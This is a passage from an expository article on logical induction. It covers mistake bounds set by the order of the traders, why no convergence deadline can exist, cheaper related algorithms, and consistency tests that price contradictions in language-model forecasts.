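A run can still test the algorithm's own guarantees. After every update, a program can check that the combined trader's largest possible gain is within the day's tolerance. Flint's printed run seems to fail this check on its second day.

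Running a logical inductor also lets a tester measure its accuracy on sentences that a computer settles later. A tester could record the prices of sentences like "the 5,000th digit of π is a 7", calculate the digits, and compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between the price and the outcome (1 or 0). A constant price of 10 cents scores about 0.09 if a tenth of the digits are sevens, so if a market scores worse than that, its prices are not yet useful for these sentences. This test measures how accurate the prices are, but it doesn't show whether the market meets the logical induction criterion.

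Checking the theorem itself would require a proof assistant. The algorithm's slowness would not be an obstacle, because proving that the algorithm meets the criterion doesn't require running the market. A program extracted from the formal proof would also remove doubts like those about Flint's printout.

### Why nobody can set a deadline

A user might want to know how long to wait before trusting a price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can answer this in general, for any logical inductor over a theory as strong as PA:

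1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day. If the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1 after that day.
2. Given a sentence, run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a margin and a day past the deadline on which the price is still too low.
3. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does.
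4. If it isn't a theorem, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds.
5. The two searches together would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

A better implementation can't avoid this result. It rules out a single rule that covers all theorems, but not guarantees about particular kinds of mistake.

### The order of the traders

One such guarantee follows from the weights that the algorithm gives its traders. Suppose the market prices a new sentence and its negation every day. A trader starts buying both when their prices add up to less than $1, and buys a full share of each when they add up to 90 cents or less. Exactly one of the shares will pay $1, so the trader never loses money and makes at least 10 cents on each day that the prices add up to 90 cents or less.

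Because this trader never loses, the budgets never restrict its copies. If it is number *k* on the list, the copies' weights add up to 2<sup>−k</sup>, and their total weighted gains stay below $3, the same limit as for a single copy. The trader therefore gains less than 3 × 2<sup>k</sup> dollars. Dividing this by 10 cents gives a limit on the number of mistakes after the trader enters the market.

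| Place on the list | Limit on the trader's gains | Limit on days with a 10-cent mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | 60 |
| 10 | $3,072 | about 31,000 |
| 20 | $3.1 million | 31 million |
| 50 | $3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The limit caps the number of mistakes but doesn't determine when they stop. It is a worst case, and the market may learn much faster. Still, the limit doubles for each place a trader is further down the list, and the theory doesn't specify the order of the traders. A programmer could fill the first billion places with a trader that does nothing. Any prices would then pass the search for a billion days, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

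The order in which traders join therefore plays much the same role as AIXI's reference machine, but a bad choice does less harm. A bad reference machine can stop AIXI from ever learning, while a bad order only delays a logical inductor's learning, because the inductor receives new theorems whatever its prices are and every efficient trader eventually joins.

The order of the traders also affects the running time. Each trader on the standard list has its own time limit, and an early trader with a generous limit slows down every later day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "underspecified" because it depends on the traders' order and limits, and on the order in which the program tries prices. They leave open how running time trades off against the speed of convergence.

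### Cheaper markets and what they lose

Paying traders only when a theorem prover settles a sentence would save the work of valuing their shares in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market run this way would estimate whether a sentence is provable. If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, shares in the sentence and in its negation never pay, so an accurate market would price both near 0. Valuing shares in every plausible world makes the two prices add up to $1 in the long run.

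Another way to reduce the computation is to price only one thing at a time. "Defensive forecasting", an earlier approach that *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) describes as similar in spirit, gives a single probability for the next observation, which is either 0 or 1. With only one price to find, a program can start with the interval from 0 to 1 and keep halving it until the trader no longer buys or sells. This avoids the exponential search over lists of prices, but it also leaves out the connections between sentences that made the search necessary.

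### Estimating frequencies without a market

A year before logical induction, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) set a narrower goal in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They define a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 27 and the second is 3<sup>27</sup>, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, and they doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit.

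About 30.1% of ordinary powers of 3 start with a 1, as Benford's law predicts. If there is no shortcut for calculating the first digit, 30.1% is also the sensible probability that one of these huge numbers starts with a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for this sequence converge to that value. A programmer could write the number into the code, so the generalised test requires convergence to the correct probability on every sequence of sentences whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from tosses of a biased coin.

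Their algorithm passes the generalised test by looking for a good reference class. To estimate the probability of sentence number *N*, it does the following:

1. It takes each fraction 0/*N*, 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1 as a candidate.
2. It goes through short programs that each pick out a class of sentences containing number *N*.
3. For each pair of classes, it counts how many of the earlier sentences in both have turned out true, among those it can settle in time.
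4. It prefers a candidate if, whichever class a challenger picks, some simple class can be found where the sentences they share are true about that often.

The running time is at most proportional to T(*N*) · *N*<sup>4</sup> · log T(*N*), where T(*N*) is the time allowed for running each program. This is low compared with the running time of logical induction, but the algorithm only considers programs of up to log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. For sentence number 1,000, the limit is 10 bits, which is too few to express almost any interesting pattern, and the bound already allows a trillion program runs. To consider programs of 100 bits, *N* would have to be about 10<sup>30</sup>, which makes *N*<sup>4</sup> about 10<sup>120</sup>.

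The algorithm can still learn frequencies, and it becomes certain of a provable sentence in the unusual sense that the probabilities of its versions approach 1 as more double negations are added. For sentences that the axioms leave undecided, the paper couldn't show that these probabilities converge, or that some algorithm passing the test has limits that together obey the laws of probability. Logical inductors have both properties. The 2015 paper reports no run of its algorithm and says the code isn't optimised for efficiency.

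### Forecasting from partial knowledge

Kosoy applies the market idea to predicting a sequence of observations. Many forecasting methods assume that one of their models describes the whole environment correctly. Kosoy allows incomplete models, which describe only part of the environment. For example, a model might require every second bit to repeat the bit before it and leave the other bits unconstrained. Another might require only that each of three possible readings from a noisy sensor always has a probability of at least 10%.

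For each incomplete model, the forecaster faces gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecast ignores it. The forecaster chooses its forecast so that the gamblers together make no profit. If the true environment fits one of the models, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1, even if an adversary controls everything the model doesn't specify.

This approach can still learn one regularity in an environment too complex to model in full. One improvement over logical induction is that every forecast is a proper probability distribution from the first day. However, the theorem covers observations, not logical sentences. Kosoy uses fixed-point theorems to prove that a suitable forecast exists and deliberately leaves out computational complexity, so the result doesn't include a program to run. Kosoy does note that such a forecaster always needs more computation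 than any of its models.

### An auction for decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the market with an auction. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions and has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The hypotheses bid for control, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

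Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to some distant binary digit of π. If nobody can predict the digits, they average 0.5. The first hypothesis recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6, and the second recommends the digit and promises 0.9. Once the first can afford its bid, the second has to pay more than 0.6 to win, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. In the paper's example allowance, hypothesis *i* gets 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*. The second hypothesis then receives about 3.6 over a million rounds, enough for at most 36 wins on average.

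The order of the list matters here too. If the tenth hypothesis describes a real pattern in the digits, it would need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> rounds under the same allowance to accumulate the 0.6 required for its first win. With an allowance of 1/(√*n* · *i*²), which also satisfies the theorem's conditions, it would need fewer than 1,000.

The more generous rule makes the agent's estimates slightly less reliable. The agent's total overestimate of its rewards can't exceed the total allowance it has paid out, so over a million rounds the average overestimate is at most about 0.003 with the generous rule and 0.00002 with the original one. This is a finite guarantee, which logical induction mostly lacks, and it could be tested by running the agent. It covers only overestimation, and the guarantees about how much reward the agent earns hold in the limit.

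The auction also takes far less computation than a search over price lists. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that limit, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent does need some extra time. But the agent doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, and they leave open whether a modified version could have the coherence of a logical inductor. The agent also aims only at the reward of its current decision. They describe no experiments and end by asking whether the theory could help build better real systems.

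| Approach | What it keeps | What it gives up | Was it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford-test algorithm (2015) | Learns the frequency of truths in patternless sequences | No proof that undecidable sentences get stable or coherent probabilities | The paper reports no run |
| Incomplete models (2017) | Learns partial regularities by resisting gamblers | Logical sentences, and any account of computation | No, it is an existence proof |
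| Bounded inductive agents (2023) | Tests efficient hypotheses and learns from their records | Probabilities for sentences, and coherence | The paper reports no run |

### Betting against language models

The betting idea has been easier to try on existing forecasters. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of related events and calculated how much a trader could make from contradictions among them.

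The measure treats the answers as prices in a market where a trader earns money by moving them. Moving a price from *p* to *q* earns log(*q*/*p*) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%, which earns 1 cent whatever happens. The researchers counted a set of answers as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit was at least 1 cent.

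The same 10-point gap yields a larger guaranteed profit when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a model gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the guaranteed profit is nearly 6 cents. By this measure, a trader would immediately make an unlimited profit from the contradictory prices for "the sky is blue" in the example for Flint's program, because the program set them at exactly 0 and 1.

The test used 242 questions from prediction sites and 1,000 that a model generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. These questions were the basis for 5,000 sets of related questions covering ten logical rules. The table shows six of the rules, with failure rates for OpenAI's o1-mini. The correlations are between inconsistency and Brier score across all the forecasters, so a high value means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

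| Rule | Failures, prediction sites | Failures, news | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
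| P(A) times P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) is the average of its values with and without B | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, and some simpler rules were of little use. For all ten rules together, the correlation with accuracy was 0.62 on the prediction-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same accuracy scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the connection may come from better models doing better at everything. The number of forecasters was also small, and o1-mini is an old model, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

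Paleka and colleagues then used the trader to correct a forecaster. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, finds the trader's best prices and reports those instead of the original answers. They also applied the correction up to four times in a row. The correction made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but it didn't reliably help with other rules or with accuracy. A forecaster can follow some rules without being accurate, since one that always answers 50% satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording perfectly.

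These experiments test something very different from the logical induction criterion. The trader knows the logical relationship in advance and looks for a guaranteed profit on a single set of answers, whereas the criterion concerns every efficient trader and allows any finite amount of inconsistency. The test is closer to the classical Dutch book, and the paper doesn't cite logical induction. Both the paper and the theory suggest that satisfying many different rules at once should be hard without a consistent picture of the world, but the correction experiments didn't test this because they used at most two rules at a time.

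### Can a theory without deadlines guide design?

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, the basis of AIXI's predictions. Nobody can run that predictor, but its method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues add experts, called traders, that don't have to predict anything. For example, a trader can correct a difference between the probabilities assigned to a sentence and its double negation without using the sentence's meaning.

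They also have an argument that doesn't depend on applications. People had proposed long lists of properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, but it wasn't clear that one method could have many of them at once. One earlier proposal didn't even have a computable approximation. The logical induction algorithm provably has many of these properties, which settles the question however slowly the algorithm runs.

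*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory of logical induction gives designers neither upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do nor effective estimates of how much computation particular tasks require. It argues that a predictive theory would make some machine learning experiments unnecessary because their results would be known beforehand. Users also can't tell the logical induction algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

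Some of these demands may be impossible to meet. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing time on any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. But ARCHES asks only for estimates for particular tasks, and the limit of 60 mistakes for the first trader on the list shows that such estimates can exist.

That example doesn't help a designer much, though, because anyone who knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 100% can rescale them without a market. The market would be worth running for patterns that nobody thought to build in, but the traders that exploit those patterns are probably far down the list, where the limits are astronomically large.
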